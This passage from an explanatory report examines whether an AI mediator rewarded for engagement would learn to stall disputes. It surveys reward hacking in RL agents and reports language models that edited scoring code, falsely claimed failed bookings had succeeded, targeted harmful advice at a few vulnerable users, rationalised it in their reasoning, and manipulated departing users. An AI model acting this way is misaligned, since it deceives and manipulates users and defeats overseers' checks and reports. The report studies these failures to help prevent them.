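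The researchers also tried *context swapping*, which moves the agents between copies of the environment so that one agent's investment benefits another. This largely removed the effect in the simple experiments but didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. For mediators, it would mean passing each open dispute from one candidate version to the next. Selection among real mediators would be much weaker than in these experiments, since a company might release a new version once a month rather than every few training steps.

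### Small acts that prolong a dispute

These processes act on individual messages, so they can teach stalling without producing an elaborate scheme. Most of the messages that could keep a jersey dispute open also have good uses.

| Act | Sample line | Innocent use |
|---|---|---|
| One more clarifying question | "Was the stitching on the collar single or double?" | Establishing a fact that affects the terms |
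| A vague summary | "So there are still some things to work through." | Checking that the mediator has understood both sides |
| Reopening a closed point | "You've agreed on the refund, but are you happy about the postage?" | Preventing a premature settlement |
| Validating both grievances | "You have every right to be angry, and so does the seller." | Calming people who feel that nobody is listening |
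| Withholding a workable proposal | "I don't think we're ready to discuss terms yet." | Waiting until both sides can consider an offer calmly |
| Suggesting another session | "Let's pick this up again tomorrow evening." | Giving tempers time to cool |

Continuation labels would favour the clarifying question most directly, because a question prompts a reply. Some users already notice this habit in chatbots. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), on language models for mental health support, one participant complained that "every chat ends with a series of questions" and compared the practice to social media. A retention reward would more strongly favour suggesting another session, especially if the mediator schedules it just after the date when the program checks who has returned.

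A model can learn to validate users even if it is never rewarded for engagement. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that training on people's choices between two responses favours whichever one feels more supportive at that moment, often because it agrees with the user. When a user grows more agitated, a model trained this way tends to keep the conversation going when it should end it. In a dispute between a buyer and a seller, it could tell each of them in separate chats that they are right, and both would then have less reason to compromise.

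A mediator could also become vague and repetitive simply because nothing in its training rewards progress. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) compares two role-played conversations in which one character is supposed to learn about the other's work. An agent trained with a reward for pursuing that goal kept asking about particular cases. Without that reward, the two characters exchanged compliments from the ninth turn to the seventeenth and never returned to an earlier question. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one pair of conversations.

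If each of the six acts became common enough to add one exchange to the average dispute, a case that would have taken four exchanges would take ten. An auditor who read the messages one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

### Whose intention?

A developer could reward message counts for convenience, without thinking about how disputes end. Another might see cases getting longer after every release, guess the reason, and keep the reward because revenue is rising too. Neither developer has told the mediator to stall, but the second has knowingly allowed it.

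*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes the first developer's mistake in general terms. Reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. The developer wants people to reach agreements they're happy with, and believes that people who find a mediator useful keep writing to it. Rewarding the mediator for those messages trains it to keep people writing, even when they don't find it useful.

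Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss AI systems that learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it, and insist that the designers remain responsible for safety (*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*). *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that, in law, an AI system's intention can be inferred from its designer's intentions or from its foreseeable effects. On that view, a company that rewards a mediator for prolonged use couldn't escape blame just by showing that nobody had asked for delay.

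In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not generally aim at reward. Reward is a number the training program uses to determine how to change the model's parameters. These changes strengthen whatever processing led to the rewarded action, which need not include any thought about reward. If the mediator asked about the stitching because the parties had just mentioned the jersey's quality, training strengthens the habit of picking up on such remarks. The mediator then asks too many questions without planning to stall.

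*Two notions of a goal*, an essay that discusses Turner's claim, distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success used in training. The two can differ completely once training stops. A deployed mediator with fixed parameters receives no more reward, but it can keep stalling for as long as the company runs it. Turner's argument therefore gives us reason to doubt that the mediator wants reward, but no reason to expect it to settle disputes promptly.

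A model could also come to aim at keeping the parties talking. All six acts in the table earn reward because they prolong the conversation. Learning a separate habit for each takes many examples, whereas a model that learns the general goal can choose a suitable act in a situation it has never met. Large language models are also trained on a lot of text about engagement metrics and how companies train AI systems, so they don't have to learn the idea of keeping people engaged from scratch during reinforcement learning. If a model reasons in writing about how to keep the parties engaged before it sends a message, training that rewards the message will also strengthen that reasoning.

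Stalling would be harder to fix if the mediator aimed to keep people talking than if it only had a habit of asking questions. The developer could stop the habitual stalling by banning questions after the fourth exchange, but a mediator with that aim might turn to vague summaries or suggest another session.

### A test for intention

Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, though they add that researchers don't agree on how to establish this. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition that an observer can test. Under it, an agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if another action would be just as good for the agent if guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

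In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have started the fire if he were going to get it anyway. But he would still have started it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. The full definition also covers agents with several reasons for acting, none of which would be enough alone.

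This separates a slow mediator from one that aims at delay. A mediator that asks for the original listing prolongs the dispute by one exchange, but seeing the listing would be no less useful if that extra exchange were guaranteed anyway. The delay is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car.

Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that uses only behaviour. The observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. When a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 gave its first answer partly to get the user an ambulance.

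A researcher could pause the refund case at the fourth exchange and add a notice that the platform will keep the conversation going for ten more exchanges, whatever the parties agree. A mediator that was asking about the stitching to prolong the conversation would no longer need to, so it should propose the trade, while one that asks out of habit should keep asking. The notice gives an ordinary mediator no reason to hurry, so settling sooner because of it would be suspicious.

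The test can mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, but more likely the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. The platform's notice could likewise affect the mediator for some unrelated reason, so a researcher would have to try several wordings and several ways of guaranteeing more conversation.

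### Why training might not produce stalling

A mediator with an incentive to stall may not learn to do it. According to Carroll and colleagues, a system may fail to act on an incentive because it has limited data, too little training or low capacity, or because it gets stuck on a mediocre policy. Some of these limits matter less as models improve. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, selection increased the shift in users' interests only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

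Developers have also usually trained a language model to answer requests, so it might start out proposing the obvious trade 90% of the time. At that rate, holding gained only 0.7 of a point in the settle-or-hold model. But the language model has also learned to ask questions and sympathize, which is just as useful for stalling as for helping.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, known as a KL penalty. For a single choice between settling and holding, its effect has a simple form:

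new odds of holding = old odds × exp(A/λ)

Here A is the extra return from holding, and λ is the weight of the penalty. If the original model holds 10% of the time and A is 0.7, the share can rise to about 18% with a weight of 1 and to 99% with a weight of 0.1. A strong enough penalty can therefore prevent most stalling, but it also limits what the mediator can learn about settling disputes. Peng and colleagues used a weight of 0.01, on a different reward scale, and their chats still became longer.

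A long delay between an action and its reward makes it harder to tell how much the action contributed. Suppose half of all parties return after a week, and one extra question raises that to 51%. A researcher would need about 39,000 disputes with the question and as many without it to detect the difference reliably. Training doesn't have to pass a statistical test at each step, but the same noise affects it, and a small mediation service might never have enough cases.

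This protection is weaker on a large marketplace, and developers also look for ways around the delay. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) starts from an ideal reward for a recommender system, based on whether a user returns within a set time, then defines a proxy for retention based on later behavior, such as clicking on or saving subsequent items. A mediation company could similarly reward replies within the hour. With continuation labels, the developer waits only until someone answers.

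Training also can't strengthen an action that the mediator never tries. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) simulated pairs of learning agents that took turns making proposals and could veto each other's. After two million rounds, many pairs agreed often while following rules that one agent could have gained by breaking. The agents had rarely tested those rules. These agents were much simpler than language models, but a mediator could similarly miss a kind of stalling that would increase its reward. To hold back a proposal until just before the parties lose patience, it would have to time several messages correctly before it earned any extra reward. Asking one more question is easier to learn, because language models already do it and it usually gets an immediate reply.

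## Have other reinforcement learning agents learned to avoid finishing a task?

Agents much simpler than an AI mediator have learned to keep collecting reward instead of finishing the task their designers set. Most documented cases involve games or simulated vehicles.

### Going in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that starts out falling over will rarely reach a distant goal by luck, so they used *shaping*, the addition of smaller rewards along the way. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal but lost nothing for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Riding in circles of the right size is also very stable, which made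 this behaviour easy to learn.

An example with invented numbers shows why circling earned more reward. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns 1 point for each metre of progress, with no penalty for riding away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. A circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle 60 metres closer to the goal and then takes it 60 metres back, so each lap earns 60 points. A lap is about 188 metres long, so circling earns only about a third as much per metre, but the agent can keep doing it indefinitely. Without discounting, it has earned more than the direct ride after 17 laps. If the agent lost 1 point for each metre it rode away, a lap would earn nothing. Randløv and Alstrøm later trained agents that reached the goal.

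A developer who rewarded a mediator for progress instead of message counts could make the same mistake. Suppose the buyer wants $60 back, the seller offers $20, and the mediator earns a point for every dollar by which the gap narrows. It earns 20 points when the seller goes up to $40. If the mediator then mentions the buyer's hostile review and the seller angrily goes back to $20, the mediator loses nothing and can earn the 20 points again. Subtracting a point for every dollar by which the gap widens would remove the gain from repeating this cycle. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves a general version of this result.

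Ng, Harada and Russell also pass on a story about a soccer-playing agent. Possession matters in soccer, so its developers rewarded it for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. This reward is closer to one that counts a mediator's interactions, since a mediator also has to exchange messages with the parties to settle a dispute, but the messages have little value in themselves.

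A Lego robot from 2004 learned to loop over the start of a marked path instead of following it to the end. It earned reward for staying on the path and could only go forward, left or right, so its designers thought it would have to follow the path to the end. But by alternating two combinations of these moves, it zigzagged slowly backwards, then drove along the first straight stretch again. The researchers couldn't base the reward on the robot's position because its sensors were too limited, so they added a reward for moving forward. Banning one way of stalling could also fail with a mediator, because it might combine permitted actions to get the same result.

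People retell these anecdotes because they are funny. They show that a reward can produce circling, but not how often it does. Knox and Stone's experiments with the simulated car are better evidence of its frequency. None of these agents had to keep a person interested. They could return to the ball or the same straight stretch of path indefinitely, but a buyer who has seen the seller's offer collapse twice will probably leave.

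### A boat that outscored people

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, repeatedly caught fire and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

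The researchers who trained the agent used the score that came with the game and assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, although the researchers hadn't designed these points to guide the agent. A developer who trains on the message count in a server log similarly uses a ready-made number.

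In the settle-or-hold model, the lagoon corresponds to a dispute with no resolution bonus and a drop-out rate of zero. Real mediation would rarely favour stalling that much. Someone who saw only the boat's scores would have concluded that it raced better than people, though its behaviour was obvious to anyone who watched it. A team that judged its mediator only by weekly engagement figures could similarly mistake stalling for good mediation.

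OpenAI listed several possible remedies but did not report using any of them to fix the boat. It thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. For a mediator, people would have to judge whole disputes, since each message in a stalled one can look reasonable. Another remedy was to train the agent on many similar games, so that it could infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish. OpenAI warned that this inference could also go wrong in a new setting.

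Human oversight has failed in a similar game. In Road Runner, agents have learned to get themselves killed near the end of the first level so they can replay it and collect the same points again. In 2017, researchers trained a neural network on human decisions to block such deaths. The network made mistakes when the agent was in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent learned to get itself killed there instead. A mediator still rewarded for longer disputes would be under the same pressure to find needless questions that a filter fails to block.

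### Learning from people who finish

OpenAI's remaining suggestion was to have the agent imitate people. Since nearly everyone who plays a racing game tries to finish, an agent that copied them would too. A developer could similarly train a mediator on transcripts of skilled human mediators and leave engagement out of the reward. But one popular form of imitation learning can still teach an agent to avoid finishing.

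In *adversarial imitation learning*, a second model, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the human demonstrations rather than the agent. The agent gets a higher reward when its actions look more human. Developers commonly turn D into a reward with one of two formulas, shown here with natural logarithms.

| D for one message | Reward from −log(1 − D) | Reward from log D |
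|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 |

Both formulas rank the messages in the same order, but the first gives every message a positive reward and the second gives every message a negative one. Once the episode ends, the agent's reward is zero forever. The first formula therefore leads the agent to stall, which researchers call *survival bias* in this setting, and the second leads it to end the episode too early.

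*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* shows that a perfect discriminator would not solve this. In the paper's example, the discriminator gives a fixed positive reward whenever the agent does what the expert would do in its current situation, and zero otherwise. Suppose an expert mediator settles the refund case in six messages, each worth 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.99, copying the expert earns about 5.9 points. Now suppose the agent copies the first five messages, then sends one that returns the parties to the start instead of closing the case. That message earns nothing, but the agent can then repeat the five that earn points. If the parties never leave, the loop is worth about 84 points. If 5% of them leave after each message, it is still worth 14.4, compared with 5.2 for copying the expert to the end.

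The loop depends on the parties returning to the same situation, which people don't do because they remember that the mediator has already asked for the listing. A discriminator that reads the whole transcript would also detect the repetition. A mediator trained this way would therefore need new questions that a human mediator might plausibly ask. Language models are good at producing such questions, and under the first formula even an implausible one earns a small reward.

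The choice of formula is easy to overlook because each works well on some tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues observe in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that the always-positive reward has worked well in environments that require a survival bonus. The always-negative reward suits tasks with a penalty per step and can't learn a survival bonus. A developer who tested the positive formula on casual conversation, where continuing is usually fine, might see good results and then use it for disputes.

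Kostrikov and colleagues' solution is to stop treating the end as worth zero. They add an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and have the program learn a reward for being in it. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) gives the resulting return for the final step, T:

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a) + γ²r(s_a) + …

Here r(s_T, a_T) is the reward for the last action and r(s_a) is the learned reward for the absorbing state. If r(s_a) is 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, the rewards after the end are worth 99 points in total. The settle-or-hold model required the same bonus when the parties never leave, so the agent no longer loses anything by finishing.

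The program learns the value from the demonstrations. If human mediators usually finish in six exchanges and the agent is still talking after twenty, the human records contain more time in the absorbing state than the agent's do. The discriminator then learns to associate that state with the humans, which raises the reward for ending. The reward falls if the agent finishes sooner than the humans usually do.

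For disputes, a developer would need one absorbing state for settlements and another for walk-outs. Otherwise, the agent could collect the same reward by driving the parties away. The method also turns a task of limited length into an endless one, and developers have to add the extra states to the training environment. It can only be as good as the demonstrations, so if the human mediators were paid by the hour and took their time, the agent would learn to do the same.

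### Pausing to avoid a loss

A program can also put off an ending because the ending is bad. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, built a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. The program doesn't use reinforcement learning. It takes a short recording of a person playing and looks for values in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory that generally go up, such as the score or the level number. It then searches for button presses that raise those values, testing them on an emulator, which is software that behaves like the console.

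A program playing Tetris paused the game when it was about to lose and left it paused. Losing would presumably have lowered some of the values the program was trying to raise, and those values couldn't fall while the game was paused. This didn't exploit a bug, since any player can pause the game.

A mediator could learn to avoid finishing in a similar way even without an engagement reward. Suppose it earns 10 points for a settlement and loses 10 if the parties walk out, which they will do if they refuse its next proposal. If they accept with probability s, proposing earns 20s − 10 points on average. A mediator that could keep the dispute open indefinitely for zero points would therefore propose only if the chance of acceptance was above 50%.

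Unlike a paused Tetris game, a dispute can end while the mediator delays, because the parties can walk out. If 5% of them leave after each round of delay, holding forever is worth about −8.4 points at a discount factor of 0.99, because the penalty almost always arrives in the end. Making a proposal is then better than holding whenever the chance of acceptance is above about 8%. With a drop-out rate of 1%, that threshold rises to about 25%. Much depends on how the company records a case that has gone quiet. If the case counts as "open" rather than as a walk-out, delay would work like the pause button, because the mediator could suggest another session, the parties could fail to turn up, and no penalty would ever follow.

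Murphy's program also shows how a measure of progress can end up measuring time. One ordering of memory values, derived from about 4,000 frames of Super Mario Bros., rose most smoothly between levels, when the game ignores the player's input. Murphy thought the values were probably timers counting frames. He judged this a poor objective and got better ones by sampling from across the recording. A reward model trained on records of successful mediations could similarly reward the number of messages instead of progress, because that number also rises steadily before every settlement.

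### Extra turns in language-model agents

There is much less evidence about language-model agents that work through a task over many turns. The cases closest to stalling, both already described, are the longer chats that Peng and colleagues reported and the padded answers to mathematics problems that Cheng and colleagues reported, and only the chats involved extra turns.

A developer can easily create a reward that should produce extra turns. Suppose an agent answers questions with the help of a search engine. To teach it the correct format, its developer gives it 0.1 points for each valid search and 1 point for a correct final answer, and allows up to 20 searches. On a question that needs one search, the agent earns 1.1 points if it answers promptly and 3 points if it uses all 20 searches first. The search engine accepts every search, so only the cap limits the waste. A mediator that looked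 up the same order repeatedly would also meet little resistance, since the parties would notice only a short wait.

Recent language-model agents are better known for cutting tasks short than for prolonging them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that recent models had changed the code that scored their work or submitted a stored reference answer they had found. They took these shortcuts because the tasks gave credit for a finished result. A mediator trained only on a resolution bonus would have a similar reason to record a premature settlement. The circling boat found its lagoon by chance during training, whereas a language model that can read scoring code and work out how to satisfy it could also work out how to satisfy a rule that rewards each exchange.

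## What has training on engagement done to chatbots?

Several companies and research groups have tuned chatbots, mostly ones for casual conversation and role-play, to keep people talking. These chatbots run on language models, as a mediator agent would, and their users can leave at any time.

### Choosing the reply most likely to get an answer

Users of Chai, the app behind the continuation labels described earlier, talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine and colleagues started with GPT-J 6B, an open language model with six billion parameters. They used a version fine-tuned on novels because training on ordinary conversation had made the chatbot bland.

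Irvine and colleagues used a technique known as *best-of-N*. Whenever a user wrote, the chatbot drafted four replies, a much smaller reward model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The technique leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged. They treated it as a first step towards reinforcement learning, which they did not use.

Best-of-N also limits how much the chatbot's behaviour can change. With four drafts, no reply can become more than four times as likely as before. If a mediator agent asks about the jersey's stitching in 1% of its drafts, choosing the best of four can raise that to about 3.9% at most, and choosing the best of 20 to about 18%. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round of training starts from the behaviour the previous round produced.

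Even so, conversations became up to 70% longer, according to the paper's abstract. The gain grew by about 11 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of labeled training messages, and reached about 50% with 24 million of them. The researchers' fitted line gives a gain of only about 4% with 62,000 messages, which is roughly how many a mediation service would have after handling 10,000 disputes with six mediator messages in each. A large marketplace could have hundreds of times more.

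Irvine and colleagues also ran a thirty-day test with new users, comparing three reward models with no reward model. One model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new version, an option Chai offers for any reply. The third predicted whether both would happen.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
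|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The continuation label lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. The share of replies that users rejected fell by about 8% or 9% with all three reward models, so fewer rejections don't explain the difference in retention. A mediation company that wanted repeat customers might still do better with a label based on rejected messages. This would also remove much of the incentive to stall, because people have little reason to reject a message that correctly records terms they have just accepted.

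This might not carry over to disputes. Chai's users return because they enjoy the app, whereas a buyer waiting for a refund decision has to return even if the mediator is bad. Irvine and colleagues also measured only engagement, retries and ratings. They took longer conversations as a sign that users were enjoying themselves and did not check what the extra messages contained.

### Replies that provoke

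Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used conversations between members of the public and BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had put online, with 3.1 million messages from each side. They trained several classifiers on these conversations, each to predict a different sign that a chatbot message had been well received. The simplest sign was whether the user replied at all. Others were whether the user wrote at least 20 words, or wrote at least five words that an emotion classifier rated as joyful.

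For each sign, BlenderBot generated 20 replies and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, labelled 200 of the chosen replies for various kinds of undesirable behaviour. Its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time. Hired annotators separately compared the chosen replies with those of the ordinary chatbot. The last column below gives the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost.

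| Replies chosen to get | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic questions | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary chatbot) | 17% | 9% | 3% | – |
| Any reply | 24.5% | 12.5% | 5% | −1 |
| At least 20 words | 17% | 12.5% | 4.5% | +12 |
| A joyful reply | 8.5% | 6% | 8% | +9.5 |

The most controversial chatbot was the one that chose messages likely to get any reply. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have been provoking users into responding one more time. This is the closest published result to a mediator that keeps a quarrel going. A mediator could provoke a reply just as easily, for example by telling the buyer, "The seller seems to think you misread the listing on purpose."

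The evidence for this effect is modest. The increase from 17% to 24.5% is 15 replies out of 200. If the two samples are treated as independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The increase in unfriendly replies is even smaller and could easily be chance. The difference between aiming for any reply (24.5%) and aiming for a joyful one (8.5%) is much clearer.

User ratings might not reveal the problem. Annotators clearly preferred the replies chosen to draw at least 20 words in response, even though they were unfriendly more often than the ordinary chatbot's. People can like a message overall and still be a little angrier after reading it, which matters more in a dispute than in small talk.

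When replies were rewarded for being joyful, off-topic questions rose from 3% to 8%, and Pang and colleagues suggest that such questions may keep users engaged. A mediator trained this way could be pleasant and still prolong a dispute by asking about the stitching. It might also avoid necessary bad news, such as telling the buyer that the original listing never mentioned Kobe Bryant. The researchers acknowledge that discouraging controversial messages could prevent people from discussing serious matters.

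Pang and colleagues never sent the new replies to users, so they don't know whether the provocative ones would have worked. They also couldn't train an effective classifier to predict how many more messages a user would send in the conversation. Their results are therefore about getting the next reply, not about planning to prolong a conversation.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's chatbot

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a social chatbot. Its developers built 15 versions, the twelfth of which scored very well with the project's reward model but very badly with users. They released eight of the versions after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of those eight raised engagement in seven-day A/B tests.

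The developers measured engagement in two ways. *Breadth* is the average share of days on which a user engages with the chatbot. *Depth* is the total engagement of those who use it at least once during the test. The best versions raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 19.4%. Some of the improvement came from new features rather than training. Letting users ask for images, for instance, raised breadth by 1.7%. If a company chose between mediators by these measures, a mediator could score higher on breadth by spreading a dispute over more days and on depth by adding messages.

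The reward came mainly from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two responses. The developers trained the chatbot on one response at a time, each following a fixed stretch of earlier conversation, so the reward for a response couldn't reflect what the user did ten messages later. If a habit of prolonging conversations increased engagement only in the long run, the A/B tests could select for it, but reinforcement learning couldn't directly train the chatbot to do it.

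The developers also built models that predict what users will do, including whether they will continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, this prediction agreed well with the annotators' preferences. But the developers concluded that such models should not be used directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could exploit their biases. They used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help select examples for an earlier stage of training.

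Users tended to give a thumbs-up to a final, concrete answer but not to the clarifying questions that led to it. A model trained on this signal therefore preferred giving long answers over asking questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the model learned to favour flattery. Two other biases could affect any prediction of user behaviour. Some kinds of conversation get more positive signals than others, so a model can score a response by its topic instead of its quality. A model can also give too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed before the latest response.

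For a mediator, a thumbs-up label would favour the message that closes the case and undervalue the request to see the listing, which might lead to premature settlement. A continuation label would have the opposite bias. Combining the two might cancel some of the bias, but nobody has shown that it would.

In a dispute, the ten-minute limit would also mark messages as bad when they led to useful pauses. A seller may need an hour to look for the original listing, and a furious buyer may do best to wait until morning. The limit wouldn't mark most insults as bad, because people usually answer them well within ten minutes.

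The developers don't describe a training run in which rewarding continued conversation made chats needlessly long. Their conclusion is an experienced team's judgement about what would go wrong, and their supporting examples mostly concern the thumbs-up. That judgement is still some evidence, because Meta had both the data and a commercial reason to use these rewards if they had worked.

Another of their experiments suggests that correcting the reward may not be enough. The chatbot was using too many emojis, so the developers removed all emojis from the responses before the reward model scored them. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on. Similarly, if a developer replaced a mediator's engagement reward but kept training it on transcripts of stalled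 disputes, the mediator could still learn to keep disputes open.

The developers tested for unsafe responses and tracked faults such as a preachy tone. These are properties of the messages, so measuring them would not show whether a safe, friendly message had wasted the user's time.

### A booking assistant that hid a failure

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined harm in much more detail. The researchers rewarded their chatbots for user ratings, not engagement, and used a language model to simulate the users. Their main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already received safety training.

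In each round of training, the chatbot held many conversations and the simulated users rated its messages. The program then made the messages in the best-rated conversations more likely and those in the worst-rated ones less likely. Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings tested.

In one setting, users described a problem such as gambling or drug use and rated the chatbot highly if it supported what they wanted to do, so it learned to encourage them. In another, users were unsure whether to try something risky, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a third, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

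The fourth setting was the closest to mediation. A user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. Sometimes it carried on as if it had never tried to book, for example by asking for more information.

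These additional questions look very much like stalling, because they prolong the conversation without bringing the user any closer to a ticket. The chatbot wasn't rewarded for length itself, but asking questions put off a bad rating, much as pausing Tetris put off a loss. A mediator trained on the parties' ratings could similarly keep asking questions when it has no proposal that both sides would like. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so it's unclear how long the chatbot would have kept asking questions. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

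### Targeting a few users

At first, every simulated user could be swayed into rewarding harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made most of the users in the therapy-like setting give sensible ratings, leaving as few as 2% who would reward harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background information and gave harmful advice only to them.

A mediator could have a similar reason to treat people differently. In the settle-or-hold model, a 10-point resolution bonus makes settling the best policy when 20% of parties drop out each round, but holding is better when only 1% do.

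Suppose 2% of disputes have this low drop-out rate and the mediator can tell which ones. It settles the other 98% as soon as they are ready and holds the 2% for an average of 100 rounds. Once ready, the median dispute still takes one round to settle, and most customers would call the service quick. The average rises to about three rounds, so an auditor would learn more from the longest cases than from the typical one.

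General safety tests might also miss this. Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through standard tests for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The scores often barely changed. When only 2% of users were open to harmful advice, the scores were the same as the original model's.

Reading the model's reasoning would not reliably help either. Williams and colleagues asked one of the trained therapy chatbots to reason in writing before it replied, which it hadn't done during training. It nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, even when that meant misreading what the user had said. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". A stalling mediator might likewise write that the buyer needs more time to feel heard, which would be hard to dispute because it is sometimes true.

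One of the two main remedies the researchers tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was getting better.

The other remedy was to have a second language model read the training conversations and discard any it classified as harmful. This often helped, though none of the four versions tested was clearly best. The booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer people away from booking at all. The second model could easily detect a lie, but it classified discouraging remarks about the weather in New York as harmless.

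Stalling would probably be as hard to filter out as those remarks, since each message in a stalled dispute can look just as harmless.

Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour, although the researchers tuned their training less carefully. The simulated users are the weakest part of the evidence, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward bad behaviour. The researchers argue that even a small minority of real people who rate this way would be enough to produce the behaviour. That seems plausible, but the experiment assumes such people exist.

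In a milder case involving real users, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered people too much. The company later said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Small-scale A/B tests had looked good before the release.

### When users say goodbye

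For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps already on the market. A language model wrote the user's messages, and after four exchanges it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses to these farewells from each app.

In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the responses were attempts to manipulate the user into staying. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, while others hinted at something interesting still to come or described the character physically holding the user back. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellness, made no such attempts.

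The researchers then tested whether such responses keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then randomly gave each person one of six prepared responses. People who got an ordinary goodbye went on to send an average of 0.23 messages, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60. Even people who read a response in which the companion grabbed them by the arm sent 1.59.

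People's reported feelings suggest that they stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. This part of the result is less certain, because the researchers assigned the responses at random but couldn't assign the feelings. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative response, about three-quarters of the users said again that they wanted to leave. A message count would record those messages as engagement, and a continuation label would mark the manipulative response that prompted them as good.

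A mediator could easily use the most effective of these tactics. It talks to both sides, so it could tell a departing buyer that the seller has just said something interesting. The buyer has far more reason to care about that than about a chatbot's parting remark. The mediator could also use the anger that the parties usually bring to a dispute.

These tactics may be bad for business in the longer run. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the messages that extended use also made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticize it to others. These effects were strongest for needy and coercive messages. As in the Chai experiment, prolonging a conversation may not bring people back. Rewarding a mediator for retention might therefore discourage the crudest tactics but still leave it an incentive to hold back a settlement.

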